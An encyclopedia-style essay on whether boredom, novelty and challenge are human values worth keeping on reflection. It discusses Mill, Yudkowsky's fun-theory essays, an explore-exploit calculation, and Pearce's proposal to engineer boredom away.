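# Boredom, Novelty and Challenge as Human Values, and Whether to Keep Them on Reflection

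## What boredom, novelty and challenge are, and what it means to refine a preference

Most people tire of repetition, look for new things to see and do, and sometimes choose a hard task when an easy one is available. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what these tendencies are worth. They may be part of what makes a life good, or they may be habits that help people when resources are scarce and would have no point once nobody lacked anything. The dispute is much older than any prospect of altering these tendencies, but that prospect makes it practical. If a drug or a change to the brain could stop someone from being bored, that person would have to decide whether to use it.

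### Mill's question

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill ran into the problem in the autumn of 1826, at the age of 20. He had built his life around reforming society. In his *Autobiography*, published in 1873 after his death, he recalls asking himself whether it would bring him great joy if all the changes he hoped for "could be completely effected at this very instant". The answer was "No!", and with it "the whole foundation on which my life was constructed fell down". He had picked a distant goal partly because he could always make progress towards it and never use it up, but his question supposed that he had already reached it.

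Months of dejection followed, and Mill came to suspect that the flaw in his life was a flaw in life itself. He wondered whether, if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, the pleasures of life would still be pleasures without struggle or privation to sustain them. He had a similar but smaller fear about music. He thought the enjoyment of a tune fades with familiarity unless a break revives it or new tunes keep coming, and he was "seriously tormented" by the idea that composers would run out of good combinations of notes. According to The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom cites this episode in *Deep Utopia* (2024), his book on life in a world perfected by technology.

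Mill's "No!" is weak evidence that success would disappoint a reformer in good spirits. By his own account he was in "a dull state of nerves" when he asked himself the question. Such a mood dulls ordinary pleasures, and he would probably have said no to most things. He also wrote about the episode long afterwards. The early draft of the book dates from 1853–54, and *John Stuart Mill, the Autobiography, and the Paradox of Happiness* describes how he later cut wording that gave emotional colour to the account of his father. The general worry survives these doubts because it is about how pleasure works and does not depend on how Mill felt that autumn.

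Mill recovered without concluding that people need struggle. Reading Wordsworth in 1828, he found a kind of enjoyment that "had no connexion with struggle or imperfection" and that would grow richer as conditions improved. His friend Roebuck, whose instincts Mill describes as "those of action and struggle", at first seemed to admire Wordsworth too, but he regarded Byron's work as the poetry of human life. Mill also decided that people find happiness only by aiming at something else, such as the good of others or an art pursued for its own sake, but this advice doesn't require the pursuit to be hard.

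### Boredom and boringness

The standard short definition of boredom, from the psychologists Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues (2012) in *The Unengaged Mind*, is "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". The wanting matters as much as the inability. A man dozing contentedly on a bench is not bored, because there is nothing else he wants to be doing. Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, lists dissatisfaction, restlessness and weariness as essential to boredom, so a feeling that lacks any of them is something else. His everyday examples are a shop queue and a late train, where the boredom passes once the train arrives.

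By this definition, Mill was mostly not bored that winter. He reports very little desire for anything, which is closer to depression. But the border is not sharp, because he badly wanted to want things, and *Same Same but Different* (Wolff, Radtke and Martarelli, 2022) quotes Tolstoy's description of boredom as the "desire for desires".

Boredom is also a lasting trait, which psychologists call boredom proneness. *Boredom Proneness*, by van Tilburg, Moynihan and colleagues, reports one definition that combines how often a person is bored, how intensely, and whether they see their life as a whole as boring. Elpidorou adds that an inclination to boredom counts only if the person is actually bored, and often. Van Tilburg and colleagues attach the name of James Harthouse, a character in Dickens's *Hard Times*, to one of the questionnaires that measure the trait. Harthouse tries the army and diplomacy,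 goes to Jerusalem, and then yachts round the world, and is bored each time.

Wolff and colleagues report that the passing state of boredom and the trait of boredom proneness correlate only moderately, so a boredom-prone person will not necessarily be the first to get bored in a dull meeting. This may be partly because questionnaires measure the trait poorly. In a longitudinal study that van Tilburg and colleagues describe, only 28% of the variation in proneness scores seemed to reflect a stable trait, and the rest was mainly measurement error and passing moods. Researchers have linked the trait to depression, gambling and low life satisfaction, but Wolff and colleagues find no comparably robust link between the state and bad outcomes. Evidence that boredom-prone people do badly is therefore weak evidence that a short spell of boredom is harmful.

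Boringness is the lack of anything new or interesting in an activity or a life, and an activity can be boring without anyone feeling bored. Wolff and colleagues give the example of a woman who sits through a boring film without being bored because she is happily planning her evening. Similarly, a 1930 report in *Nature*, cited by van Tilburg and colleagues, found less boredom among factory workers whose tasks were automated enough to let their minds wander, although the tasks were no more interesting.

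In *Boredom*, Fok (2026) doubts that being boring is an objective quality, because one patient in a doctor's waiting room can be bored while another is lost in a daydream. She also crochets, which is very repetitive, but is rarely if ever bored by it. Her other example is a holidaymaker who looks forward to a trip for weeks and is then bored by it, even though nothing about it is obviously dull.

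The cases show that no feature of a situation guarantees the feeling of boredom, but the situation can still have the feature. The hundredth row of crochet contains almost nothing that the first ninety-nine did not, whether or not the person crocheting minds. Fok's examples do support a weaker point, that whether something is boring depends on the mind encountering it. A chess position that is stale to a grandmaster may interest a beginner. But depending on what a person already knows is different from depending on how that person feels, and the difference matters when somebody proposes to change only the feeling.

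### Novelty, variety, challenge and effort

Something is novel when it is new to a particular mind. Variety is how much the parts of a life, or the lives in a world, differ from one another. A family that rotates the same seven dinners every week has variety, but after a month none of the dinners is new. Someone learning the piano who practises one piece every evening has hardly any variety, yet may find something new in it each time.

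The piano case relies on a stricter sense of novelty, in which something counts as new only if a mind can still learn from it. A page of random digits is new in the looser sense to whoever opens it, but not in the stricter sense, because there is nothing to learn from it. The same life can be full of novelty in one sense and lack it in the other, so it matters which one a writer means. Mill's remark about music separates novelty from variety. A break from a favourite tune restores some of the pleasure of hearing it, even though the tune is not new, whereas a new tune provides fresh pleasure.

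An activity is a challenge when it is difficult for the person doing it and calls for effort or skill. Effort alone is not enough, since an easy task can také a lot of it. Wolff and colleagues give the example of compiling the reference list for their own chapter, which they have the ability and energy to do but would rather not. Copying out two hundred addresses takes more work than a crossword at the edge of someone's ability, but only the crossword is a challenge. Because difficulty depends on the person, the same crossword is impossible for a small child and stops being a challenge for a solver who gets good enough. Wolff and colleagues note that a mathematics class far above a student's level can be as boring as a trivial one.

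Variety, challenge and new information are often missing together, which is probably why people don't distinguish them in ordinary speech. *Psychological time as information*, a paper on how people experience the passing of time, mentions a monotonous environment without variance, a routine task without challenge, and a lecture without new information as situations that cause boredom. A night watchman's shift might lack all three. Supplying one would not necessarily supply the others, since he could watch a different building each night and still have nothing difficult to do.

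### Means that people come to want for themselves

Something has instrumental value if it is worth having for what it leads to, as a train ticket is for the journey. Something has final value if it is worth having for its own sake. The same thing can have both kinds of value. Health is useful for nearly everything, and most people would also say it is good in itself.

Effort and exploration have instrumental value, since they help people find food, friends and better ways of doing things. It is disputed whether they, or the novelty and challenge they lead to, also have final value. That people first valued them as a means to other things does not settle the question. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill gives the example of money, which was originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" and whose worth lies in what it buys. Yet because money so regularly accompanies the satisfaction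 of other desires, people come to take pleasure in having it, and some misers go on wanting more after they have lost interest in anything it could buy. Mill thought the same process produced the love of fame, power and virtue, and he was glad of it, because without it life would be "very ill provided with sources of happiness". Similarly, a child who climbs trees for the fruit may grow into an adult who climbs cliffs for its own sake.

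This account of how wants arise does not show that their objects have final value, and Mill's argument from one to the other is shaky. He holds that the only evidence that a thing is desirable is that people desire it, and that happiness, by which he means pleasure and the absence of pain, is the only thing they desire as an end. Yet he grants that people desire virtue and money in themselves. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this a "naked and glaring contradiction". Mill's defence is that these things have become parts of a person's happiness and are no longer only means to it. Someone who accepts this defence can say that novelty and challenge are parts of happiness for people who love them, while someone who sides with Moore needs a separate argument about whether they are good.

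Mill himself accepted that wanting something is not always evidence that it is good. People sometimes carry on with a purpose out of habit after the pleasure has gone, and, he wrote, "that which is the result of habit affords no presumption of being intrinsically good". A retired builder who still gets up at five, hates it, and cannot stop is no evidence that early rising is valuable. People's taste for difficulty may sometimes be a habit of this kind.

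### Refining a preference

Reflective refinement means correcting one's preferences by getting better information, thinking more clearly and considering which of them one endorses. People rarely take these three steps in a tidy order.

One way to refine a preference is to correct the false beliefs behind it. Suppose a woman refuses to go back to a museum because she thinks she has seen everything in it, but there are two floors she never noticed. Her refusal is based on a mistake, and she should drop it once she learns about those floors. Her general liking for new things doesn't change.

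Another way to refine a preference is to imagine what living with each option would be like over years, not only on the first day. Mill's question was an exercise of this kind, but he pictured the reformed world at a time when nothing could please him. Once his mood lifted, he again found some excitement in working for the public good, although no fact about the reforms had changed. So an answer that a person gives only when tired, low or elated should carry less weight than one that stays the same across moods.

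The remaining step is to ask which desires one wants to have. The usual example is a smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes he did not. Mill had the reverse problem. He was convinced that sympathy with mankind would make him happy and wanted to feel it, but could not. LessWrong Wiki's *Fun theory*, an entry on a line of thought associated with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this step to people who can redesign themselves. It suggests that, on reflection, they would drop a value such as bloodlust and keep their curiosity and love of learning. It is harder to say whether they would keep boredom, which is unpleasant but may be connected to their curiosity.

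Mill doubted for a time that desires could survive this kind of scrutiny. He wrote that the habit of analysis wears away any feeling that rests only on association, and is "a perpetual worm at the root both of the passions and of the virtues". If he was right, a love of challenge might disappear under scrutiny without having been a mistake. He later thought that analysis was safe for people who also cultivated their feelings. This is one man's experience, but it points to a real difficulty for anyone who judges a desire's worth by whether it survives reflection. Theories of idealized preferences, the preferences a person would have once refinement was complete, have to address that difficulty.

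Two ideas about where refinement should lead come up repeatedly in this debate. The first is reflective equilibrium, which the political philosopher John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a state in which a person's general principles and judgements about particular cases fit together. The person reaches it by working back and forth between the two, without automatically giving priority to either. They might give up a principle that clashes with a firm judgement, or a judgement that no acceptable principle supports.

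Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer, rather than relying on what they currently say they want, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

### What preference editing would make possible

To refine a desire is to change it by thinking about it. Preference editing would change it directly, with drugs, genetic changes or software. *Deep Utopia* assumes technology about this powerful. Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, describes a world in which brain edits install new skills without study and machines do everything better than people can. The forum post *Utopic Nightmares* plays down how new such control would be, observing that people already manage their feelings by avoiding company that makes them miserable.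 But avoiding boring people is quite different from losing the capacity to find them boring.

People could keep it as it is. The world would then have to keep supplying things that hold their attention, even with all the necessary work done. Hammerton reports one of Bostrom's suggestions for this, which Bostrom calls artificial purpose. Machines would design tasks and challenges to give people something to strive for.

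People could remove boredom. The closest existing parallel is congenital analgesia, a condition in which people feel no pain and often have health problems as a result. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) recounts Bostrom's idea of replacing pain with an "exoskin", a film of tiny sensors that would pull a hand off a hot plate without any pain. A similar substitute for boredom would move people on from an activity once it had nothing more to offer them, without their feeling bored. It would be much harder to specify, because measuring whether an activity has more to offer is harder than measuring heat. Removing boredom without a substitute would end the feeling but leave boring things as boring as before.

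Or they could change what triggers boredom. An edit might make boredom take longer to set in, or it might be selective, so that a father no longer tired of reading the same bedtime story but still tired of scrolling through his phone. *Utopic Nightmares* takes this option furthest. It anticipates the objection that full control over one's emotions would remove unpredictability, and with it part of what excites people, and replies that people could edit what excites them too. This answers any complaint that people would miss something, since an edit could also stop them from missing it, but not the complaint that what they had lost was worth having.

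## The view that boredom is a value to keep

Yudkowsky argues that people who edited boredom away would lose something worth having. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he lists boredom with sympathy and consciousness among a few human qualities, and he thinks the future would lose most of its value if it lacked any one of them. Boredom is a less obvious choice than the other two, and he argues for it in this essay and two others from the same winter, *Complex Novelty* (2008) and *Value is Fragile* (2009).

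### What counts as new

*Complex Novelty* begins with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who lives as software and can rewrite his own tastes. Peer has carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand. Before that, he wrote over three hundred comic operas, proved new results in group theory and spent 67 years studying the brain. A program called his exoself switches him to a new vocation at random intervals. Yudkowsky calls the passage "utterly horrifying".

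Peer isn't bored, though, because he loves the work. Yudkowsky's complaint is that the work is boring, since the latest table leg taught Peer nothing that the earlier ones had not, and this would be true however happy Peer felt. When Yudkowsky praises boredom, he mostly means a preference for not repeating the same thing, and much less the unpleasant feeling. His argument could therefore succeed and still allow people to give up the feeling, as long as something else kept them looking for new things. A reader commenting on *In Praise of Boredom* suggests strengthening the part of the mind that approves of exploring until it no longer needs discomfort to back it up, so that people could feel wonderful all day while still doing varied and difficult things.

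Yudkowsky uses novelty in the stricter sense, to mean something that can be learned but hasn't been yet. His example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who has never seen one has to discover that certain sequences of moves swap a few pieces and leave the rest alone, and that some arrangements are impossible to reach. They learn less from a second scrambled cube, though it may still be hard, and they probably learn nothing as basic from a larger one. They learn nothing from a video game level that differs only slightly in colour from the last.

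The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008) gives this idea a mathematical form. He defines interestingness as the steepness of the learning curve, meaning the rate at which an observer gets better at compressing what it observes. Suppose a listener needs 1,000 units of memory to store a piece of music, then notices a recurring theme and needs only 700, and after another hearing needs 650. The first improvement counts as 300 units of interest and the second as 50. Random noise scores zero because nobody can find a shorter description of it. A nursery rhyme that the listener knows by heart also scores zero, because the listener can't shorten its description any further. This makes "learnable and not yet learned" precise enough to calculate, at least in simple cases. The definition doesn't settle whether this kind of interest is worth having for its own sake.

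Some readers of *Complex Novelty* found the standard too strict. Yudkowsky had said he might carve one table leg if it taught him something, and one reader asked whether he wouldn't carve four to have a table. The reader added that people enjoy plenty of things without having to justify their educational value. The objection is fair for single activities. Valuing novelty doesn't require anyone to give up a favourite soup, and Peer's life would be quite different if he carved for only an hour on Sundays.

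### Why nobody should tire of breathing

Yudkowsky thinks people should seek novelty in things between two extremes, which would include games, songs, jobs and conversations. He exempts processes so simple that people could not avoid repeating them, such as breathing or cell division, as long as they support something less repetitive. Nobody would be better off for tiring of breathing. He also exempts activities so general that they leave room for an immense range of particular cases, such as thinking. A physicist who got bored of changing her beliefs in response to evidence would not make her life fresher by believing whatever she read on an internet message board instead.

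Yudkowsky tests the idea on a conscious version of Deep Blue, the chess computer. It plays new opponents, devises new strategies, and feels that it never does the same thing twice. Then it watches its own program run and sees the same few steps every time: evaluate the position, sort the moves, extend the best one, start again. Yudkowsky admits to a "small unreasonable fear" that understanding intelligence would make his own thinking seem this repetitive. He answers that a mind able to edit itself could reasonably choose not to be bored by repetition at that level of description. One reader doubted that the problem would arise at all, since a musician who has fully analyzed a Bach partita can still love it.

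But if a mind may exempt thinking from boredom, Peer can say that he has exempted carving table legs. Yudkowsky would have to reply that the activities differ, because thinking in the same way leads to different thoughts, while carving in the same way leads to another table leg. This reply works for the extremes but is less clear for cases in between, such as a long marriage, which can count as one thing or thousands depending on how closely someone describes it.

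An activity can be boring even when it serves a goal, as when an assembly-line worker is bored by the job that pays her rent. This counts against a simpler rule that several readers proposed, that people don't tire of anything they do as a means to something else. The rule does fit some cases. A player of Super Mario Bros. presses the jump button thousands of times without minding, because jumping gets him across the level.

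Yudkowsky wants to keep a corrected version of human boredom. He expects that the existing feeling responds to things like predictability and perceived effort, which are only rough signs that there is nothing left to learn. He also doesn't think that more boredom would always be better. He imagines aliens who tire of things much faster than humans do. They might look at one day in one person's life and see no reason to look at anyone else, but they would never play a game long enough to get good at it.

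### The future that replays one experience

*Value is Fragile* describes a mind that has almost every human value and lacks only the wish not to repeat itself. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind would find the best experience available and replay it until the end of time, everywhere it could reach. In a later interview, he imagined civilisations of minds repeatedly reliving the most exciting moment ever, and said people would find it worthwhile for that moment to happen once.

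The prediction follows from a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose the mind gives every moment a score, and the value of a whole future is the sum of the scores:

V = v(e₁) + v(e₂) + … + v(eₙ)

If e* is the moment with the highest score, the best possible future repeats e* in every moment and is worth n × v(e*). This holds however many things go into the score. Even if love, beauty and triumph all count, the best future is still one loving, beautiful and triumphant moment repeated n times. The result changes only if a moment's score depends on what came before it. A reader of *In Praise of Boredom* made the same point about fruit, suggesting that perhaps we should value the whole sequence of strawberries on Tuesday and blueberries on Wednesday, rather than strawberries as such. Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, later compared this discounting of repeats with scope insensitivity, people's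 tendency to care little more about a large number of victims than about a small one.

Other values besides boredom also depend on what came before. A scientist wants to find things out, and nobody can find out the same fact twice. A father wants his daughter to grow up, which she cannot do in a replayed afternoon. A mind with these values would have reasons to avoid the loop even if it had no objection to repetition. Yudkowsky himself holds in *Value is Fragile* that people want real discoveries and real friends, not just the feeling of having them. So his example probably exaggerates how much depends on boredom alone. It works best once the scientist has nothing more to discover and the daughter has grown up, because the other values might then no longer rule out a loop, while a preference for novelty still would.

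### A means for evolution and an end for people

Yudkowsky's account of where this preference came from resembles Mill's account of the miser, with natural selection in place of habit. Ancestors who both explored and used what they already knew left more descendants. Selection gave people a collection of wants that used to have that effect, rather than the aim of leaving descendants, and people still pursue those wants when the effect is missing, as when they enjoy sex while using contraception. In the same way, he writes, "now we explore for its own sake".

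People often stay interested in new things even when they are sure that nothing useful will come of them, which suggests that they don't want novelty only as a means. They read novels about places that never existed and walk around towns they will never visit again. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on Yudkowsky's essays, objects that human boredom varies too much from task to task to be a single built-in want, since people mostly don't get bored of food or sex. He concludes that it is at least partly instrumental. That may well be right, but it is compatible with Yudkowsky's view, because people can want something both for itself and for what it brings.

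Wanting novelty for its own sake does not make it good, just as a miser's wanting coins for their own sake does not make them good. Yudkowsky answers in *Value is Fragile* that people can only judge human values by using human values. Any standard that makes boredom look like a pointless leftover also exists in human brains and has the same sort of evolutionary history. This is an effective reply to someone who dismisses boredom merely because evolution produced it, since they would have to dismiss kindness too. But it doesn't show that people would keep boredom if they thought about it carefully. Evolution also produced bloodlust, which people are likely to drop, according to the LessWrong Wiki entry on fun theory.

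### A hundred trials in a million rounds

Yudkowsky thinks it matters whether boredom is an end or a means. He agrees that every agent must choose between exploration (trying unknown options) and exploitation (repeating the best one it knows), but he denies that handling this choice well produces anything like human boredom. A small example shows why.

Suppose an agent has a fixed number of rounds to play and knows one option that yields 10 a round. Untested options yield 5 on average, so trying one loses 5 in expectation. Each trial has a 1% chance of revealing an option that yields 11 every time, and the agent knows that nothing yields more than 11.

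Let N be the number of rounds left, counting the present one. A trial costs 5 now and has one chance in a hundred of bringing an extra 1 in each of the N − 1 rounds that follow. It is worth making only if

0.01 × (N − 1) > 5

so N has to be more than 501. With 400 rounds left, the agent should stay with the option it knows.

With a million rounds left, the agent should start exploring at once and continue until it finds the better option. At a 1% chance per trial, this takes 100 trials on average and loses about 500 in payoff. The agent then collects the extra 1 for roughly 999,900 rounds and never explores again, since nothing can beat 11. Exploration takes up about one round in ten thousand, and even with a billion rounds it would still take about 100 trials. Bad luck changes little, because the agent has only about one chance in 23,000 of needing more than a thousand trials.

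Over the same million rounds, someone who likes to try something new every twentieth round makes 50,000 trials. Nearly all of them come after the discovery, when each trial earns an average of 5 points instead of 11, so the habit loses about 300,000 points. An agent that cares only about points has no reason to accept that loss, but someone who wants novelty for its own sake may find it reasonable.

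The example also predicts that an agent will stop exploring near the end of its life, when it has fewer than 502 rounds left. Yudkowsky wonders whether older people tolerate repetition better for this reason. But a reader in their sixties reported that interesting new things had become much harder to find and that their tolerance for boredom had gone down. This is only one person's report, but an efficient explorer would not become less tolerant of boredom late in life.

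### Whether any capable agent needs novelty

Yudkowsky's own example is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He expects it to think hard at first about how to harvest resources and make paperclips. As further thought brought smaller and smaller improvements, it would think less and manufacture more, always using the best method it had found so far.

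Tyler replies that this happens only because the paperclip maximizer has run out of things to discover. He argues that an agent searching a mostly unexplored space has to avoid going over the same ground, and that boredom makes it do so. Since there are always new problems to solve, he thinks almost any capable agent would have boredom as a means to its other goals. The example above did assume that nothing could pay more than 11 and that the options never changed. The table shows what happens to the agent with a million rounds when those assumptions change but a trial still costs 5. Where options expire, the agent knows when they will, and afterwards has to search again from 10.

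| Change to the example | Share of rounds spent exploring |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.01% |
| The better option expires every 10,000 rounds | about 1% |
| The better option expires every 1,000 rounds | about 10% |
| The better option expires every 500 rounds | none |
| Each discovery adds 1, and the next is half as likely | about 20%, then none |
| Each discovery adds 1, and the next is just as likely | about 99.95% |

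Tyler is right that the ceiling matters a great deal. If improvements never became harder to find, the agent would explore for almost its whole life. If they became steadily harder to find, as Yudkowsky assumes, it would explore for longer than in the original example but would still stop permanently.

No version of the agent explores because it is tired of what it has been doing. When options expire every 500 rounds, its world changes constantly, but the agent explores nothing because no discovery would last long enough to make the search worthwhile. A person in that world would still get sick of the same option. Tyler gives the example of a gold-mining agent, which he says wouldn't get bored of digging holes but would get bored of unprofitable scientific research. That is a reasonable description of an efficient miner, but the boredom Yudkowsky wants to keep would do nearly the reverse,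 making the digging tedious and the research attractive.

Tyler, another critic of *Value is Fragile*, argues that boredom will survive because, if rivals keep changing the environment, only minds that keep learning will stay powerful. He thinks evolution supports this, because long-lived animals that face varied conditions, such as parrots and dogs, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't. This is a good reason to expect learning to continue while there are serious rivals, but not after one agent has won, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky. Even among rivals, selection does not always favour more thinking, since some sea squirts, as Tyler mentions, digest their own brains.

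Yudkowsky has not changed his mind. In 2025, he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing against building superintelligent AI. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of its online supplement, lists the claim that AIs "would inevitably value novelty and variety and the creative spirit" among the common arguments for rushing ahead. They reject this claim, arguing that not every kind of mind would develop curiosity. This applies the position of the 2009 essays to machines that companies are now trying to build. They also deny that they are merely prejudiced in favour of humans, and write elsewhere in the supplement that their love for friends and neighbours does not feel so different from their love for the strange minds that humanity might one day build or meet.

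An agent without boredom might still do interesting things. One critic predicted that a paperclip maximizer's life would make better books than any yet written, because it would solve harder problems than people do. Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure anybody would be there to see it, and was confident that nobody would enjoy it. His reply shifts the argument from boredom to consciousness. If the critic is right, leaving out boredom would not by itself make such a future dull, at least while the hard problems lasted.

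### People who are happy with repetition

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether this account described the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning with the same approach year after year, as long as the money, sex and status keep coming. They do want a new car every year and a promotion every two, but in his view they want these as signs of status and do not expect to learn anything from them. If he is right, the preference Yudkowsky wants to carry into the future belongs to a minority.

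One reply was that Hanson overlooked the variety in ordinary lives. The people he describes don't eat the same food every day or see the same film on every trip to the cinema, and they would probably find a life as repetitive as a single video game level unbearable. This seems right about the extreme case, but it shows only that most people want some variety. That is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, because variety need not teach them anything.

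Other replies looked for learning in repeated activities. A footballer practising kicks doesn't think of it as study, but his brain is learning all the time. Someone who plays the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times may be noticing finer details than a newcomer can see, or enjoying the company of friends, who are never quite the same twice. These accounts are plausible for sport and games, but less so when extended to everything. When one reader said that he noticed something new every time he rewatched *King Kong*, another answered that seeing the same film again isn't novelty in anything like the ordinary sense. It also becomes hard to say what would count against the theory, because somebody could find a new detail even in Peer's next table leg, as one reader of *Complex Novelty* did by imagining that leg number 89,402 had something crawling in it.

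Another reply is that Hanson's observation is correct but doesn't matter, because people may value novelty when they think about their lives as a whole and still neglect it from day to day, much as they value fitness but don't exercise. That is possible, but people also say flattering things about themselves when they think about their lives this way, so the claim needs evidence about what they choose after trying lives with more and less novelty.

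Hanson's objection is weaker against a modest version of Yudkowsky's view, in which a future could provide endless new things for people who want them and Mario Kart for people who don't. One commenter who took this line worried that people who need ever more complex entertainment would use far more resources than people who are happy with bowling, and wondered whether each group should get half. But the modest version no longer supports the claim that Peer is making a mistake. If he likes table legs, and nobody tricked him into liking them, he is one of the people who don't need novelty.

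### Boredom as a threat to the self

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt takes boredom seriously for a different reason, which doesn't depend on a love of novelty. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), he argues that when people are bored, their attention weakens, they notice fewer differences between things, and their minds slow down. If this went far enough, their active mental life would end. He therefore sees the urge to escape boredom as a kind of instinct for self-preservation that protects the active self, not just the body.

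Frankfurt's account fits years of empty confinement better than a late train, because a restless passenger pacing the platform is not obviously fading away. He could answer that the restlessness is the instinct at work. The danger would then lie in the state that boredom drives people out of, and the unpleasant feeling would be useful as a warning, like a smoke alarm. By his account, an edit that removed the feeling and let the mind become inactive would be a disaster that the person would not notice.

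Frankfurt's argument gives no reason to object to an edit that keeps the mind fully engaged. Peer pays close attention to his table legs and cares how many he makes, so his active self seems intact, unless such narrow work would eventually dull his attention. Yudkowsky objects to Peer anyway. People who share Yudkowsky's horror have to base it on the value of learning new things, because the danger to the self doesn't explain it.

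A reply to *Utopic Nightmares* on LessWrong also treats boredom as a useful warning, and explains the warning with a toy model. An agent estimates V, the number of future states it could reach, which is zero if it is dead, and acts to increase V. Its feeling at each moment is the latest change in V plus a constant, c. When the agent gets stuck at a point where no small step improves V, the change is zero and only c is left. For as long as it stays stuck, the agent is blissful if c is positive and suffers if c is negative. The reply suggests that human boredom is a sign that our c is negative.

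A negative c can help an agent on a low hill reach a higher one across the valley, because discomfort gets it to move downhill first. Simulated annealing, a standard method of computer search, accepts some steps that make things worse for the same reason. Raising c would make the agent happier on the low hill but leave V unchanged. The reply's objection is therefore that removing boredom would improve people's feelings without improving their lives.

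The model assumes that V measures how well a life is going, but the number of states someone could reach is an odd measure of that. A woman who commits to one career and one family closes off many futures and may be much better off. The model also supports boredom only while there is a higher hill to find. An agent already on the highest hill would keep suffering for nothing, so the sensible setting for c there would be zero or more. The reply also argues, more cautiously, that people should not remove boredom until they are sure why they have it. The *Utopic Nightmares* author accepted this as advice for now, but he thought growth might one day bring improvements so small that people should consider whether it was still worth the pleasure they gave up for it.

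## The view that boredom should be removed

The case for removing boredom is that technology may one day let us replace it with something that does the same job without the unpleasant feeling. Someone who holds this view can agree with Frankfurt, and with the LessWrong writers who treat boredom as a warning, that the urge to escape boredom is useful. Similarly, people keep smoke alarms because they are useful, but most would gladly switch to one that got everyone out of the house just as quickly without the noise.

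### If only feelings count

The simplest argument starts from hedonism, the theory that a life is good or bad for the person living it only because of how it feels.

1. Nothing makes a life better or worse for the person living it except how it feels.
2. Boredom feels bad.
3. So boredom is a cost, and only its effects could make it worth having.
4. If something else could produce those effects without feeling bad, people should use it instead.

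Nobody has a substitute for boredom yet, so the argument gives no reason to remove it today. Its first step is the most disputed. Even *In Defense of Happiness*, a defence of hedonism, opens with the concession that most philosophers consider the theory "just long enough to dismiss it".

But the argument doesn't require hedonism. It requires only that the feeling of boredom has no value of its own, which many people who love novelty would accept. The British philosopher David Pearce makes the same point about suffering in general in *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995). He observes that people who reject hedonism rarely think misery is good in itself. They think it serves a purpose, so they would have little reason to object to replacing it with something painless that served the same purpose.

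Pearce's supporters compare his project to anaesthesia. Katherine Power, in *The End of Suffering* (2006), recalls that Zurich outlawed anaesthesia for a time, that a professor of obstetrics called labour pains "desirable", and that an 1847 article in a New York medical journal called pain vital to surgery. These people had found purposes for pain that had been unavoidable, and defenders of boredom could be making the same mistake. But patients learned nothing they could act on from the pain of an operation, whereas a bored person can often leave. The comparison therefore works best when the bored person cannot leave, as on a long flight or in a hospital bed.

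### Pearce's programme

Pearce wants to use genetic engineering and nanotechnology to end suffering in every creature that can feel. He explicitly includes boredom and predicts that it will be "neurophysiologically impossible" within a few generations.

He thinks better surroundings can't achieve this, because of what psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Feedback in the brain pulls a person's mood back towards its usual level after good or bad events, so most people would sometimes be bored or miserable even in the Garden of Eden. Power reports that Pearce thinks Mill's "No!" was correct for this reason. The treadmill explains why Mill would not have stayed happy for long if his reforms had succeeded. It also correctly predicts that he would not stay miserable.

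Pearce traces boredom to the same kind of feedback, which makes the brain respond less to a repeated pleasure, and he thinks engineers could disable and replace it. As evidence, he cites rats that can stimulate their own reward circuits with an electrode. They press the lever for days, ignoring food and sleep, and never seem to tire of it. He also points out that a new scene feels familiar in déjà vu, and a familiar one feels new in the rarer jamais vu, so how new something feels doesn't always match how new it is. He concludes that every second of life could, in principle, be as thrilling as watching the Creation.

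The rat experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because an animal that can't stop wanting something is not necessarily enjoying it. In a 2025 interview with Ludwig Raal, *Happiness, Ethics, & Consciousness*, Pearce says that the "pleasure centers" these electrodes stimulate are probably better described as "desire centers". Déjà vu supports his claim that the two can separate, but in déjà vu the feeling is also false.

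According to LessWrong's *Abolitionism*, a wiki entry on Pearce's movement, Yudkowsky argues in his essay *Serious Stories* that a world without any suffering would be boring, as a story without conflict is. He would abolish only intolerable suffering and leave people able to feel mild sorrow. His argument relies on comparing living in a world to reading about it, but a happy fortnight at the seaside can be a good holiday even if it would make a poor novel. Pearce blames the dullness of imagined heavens on a lack of imagination, since people easily think up an endless variety of disasters.

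### How a pleasant signal could steer someone

Pearce wants people to go on choosing between better and worse states rather than live like the rats, but he wants even the worst of those states to feel wonderful. In the interview with Raal, he places present human feelings on a scale from −10 to +10, where zero is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Genetic changes would move the range to between +70 and +100. "Information-signalling hedonic dips" would then serve the functions that pain and distress serve now.

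This could work because a choice depends on how the options compare, and raising them all by the same amount does not change which is best. Stretching the scale doesn't change it either. Pearce gives no formula, but the simplest one that fits his numbers is

new feeling = 85 + 1.5 × old feeling

which turns −10 into 70 and +10 into 100. Suppose a woman can watch a tedious film, carry on with a puzzle that has gone stale, or go for a walk with a friend. The table shows how these might feel to her now and after three different edits.

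| | Tedious film | Stale puzzle | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feelings as they are now | −6 | −2 | +3 |
| Unpleasant feelings deleted | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| Pearce's range | 76 | 82 | 89.5 |
| Constant maximum | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With Pearce's range, she still goes for the walk, and if her friend cancels, she still prefers the puzzle to the film. The crude way to remove boredom is to delete unpleasant feelings. She then still prefers the walk, but the film and the puzzle feel the same, so she can no longer tell which is worse. If she always feels as good as possible, her feelings give her no reason to do anything in particular.

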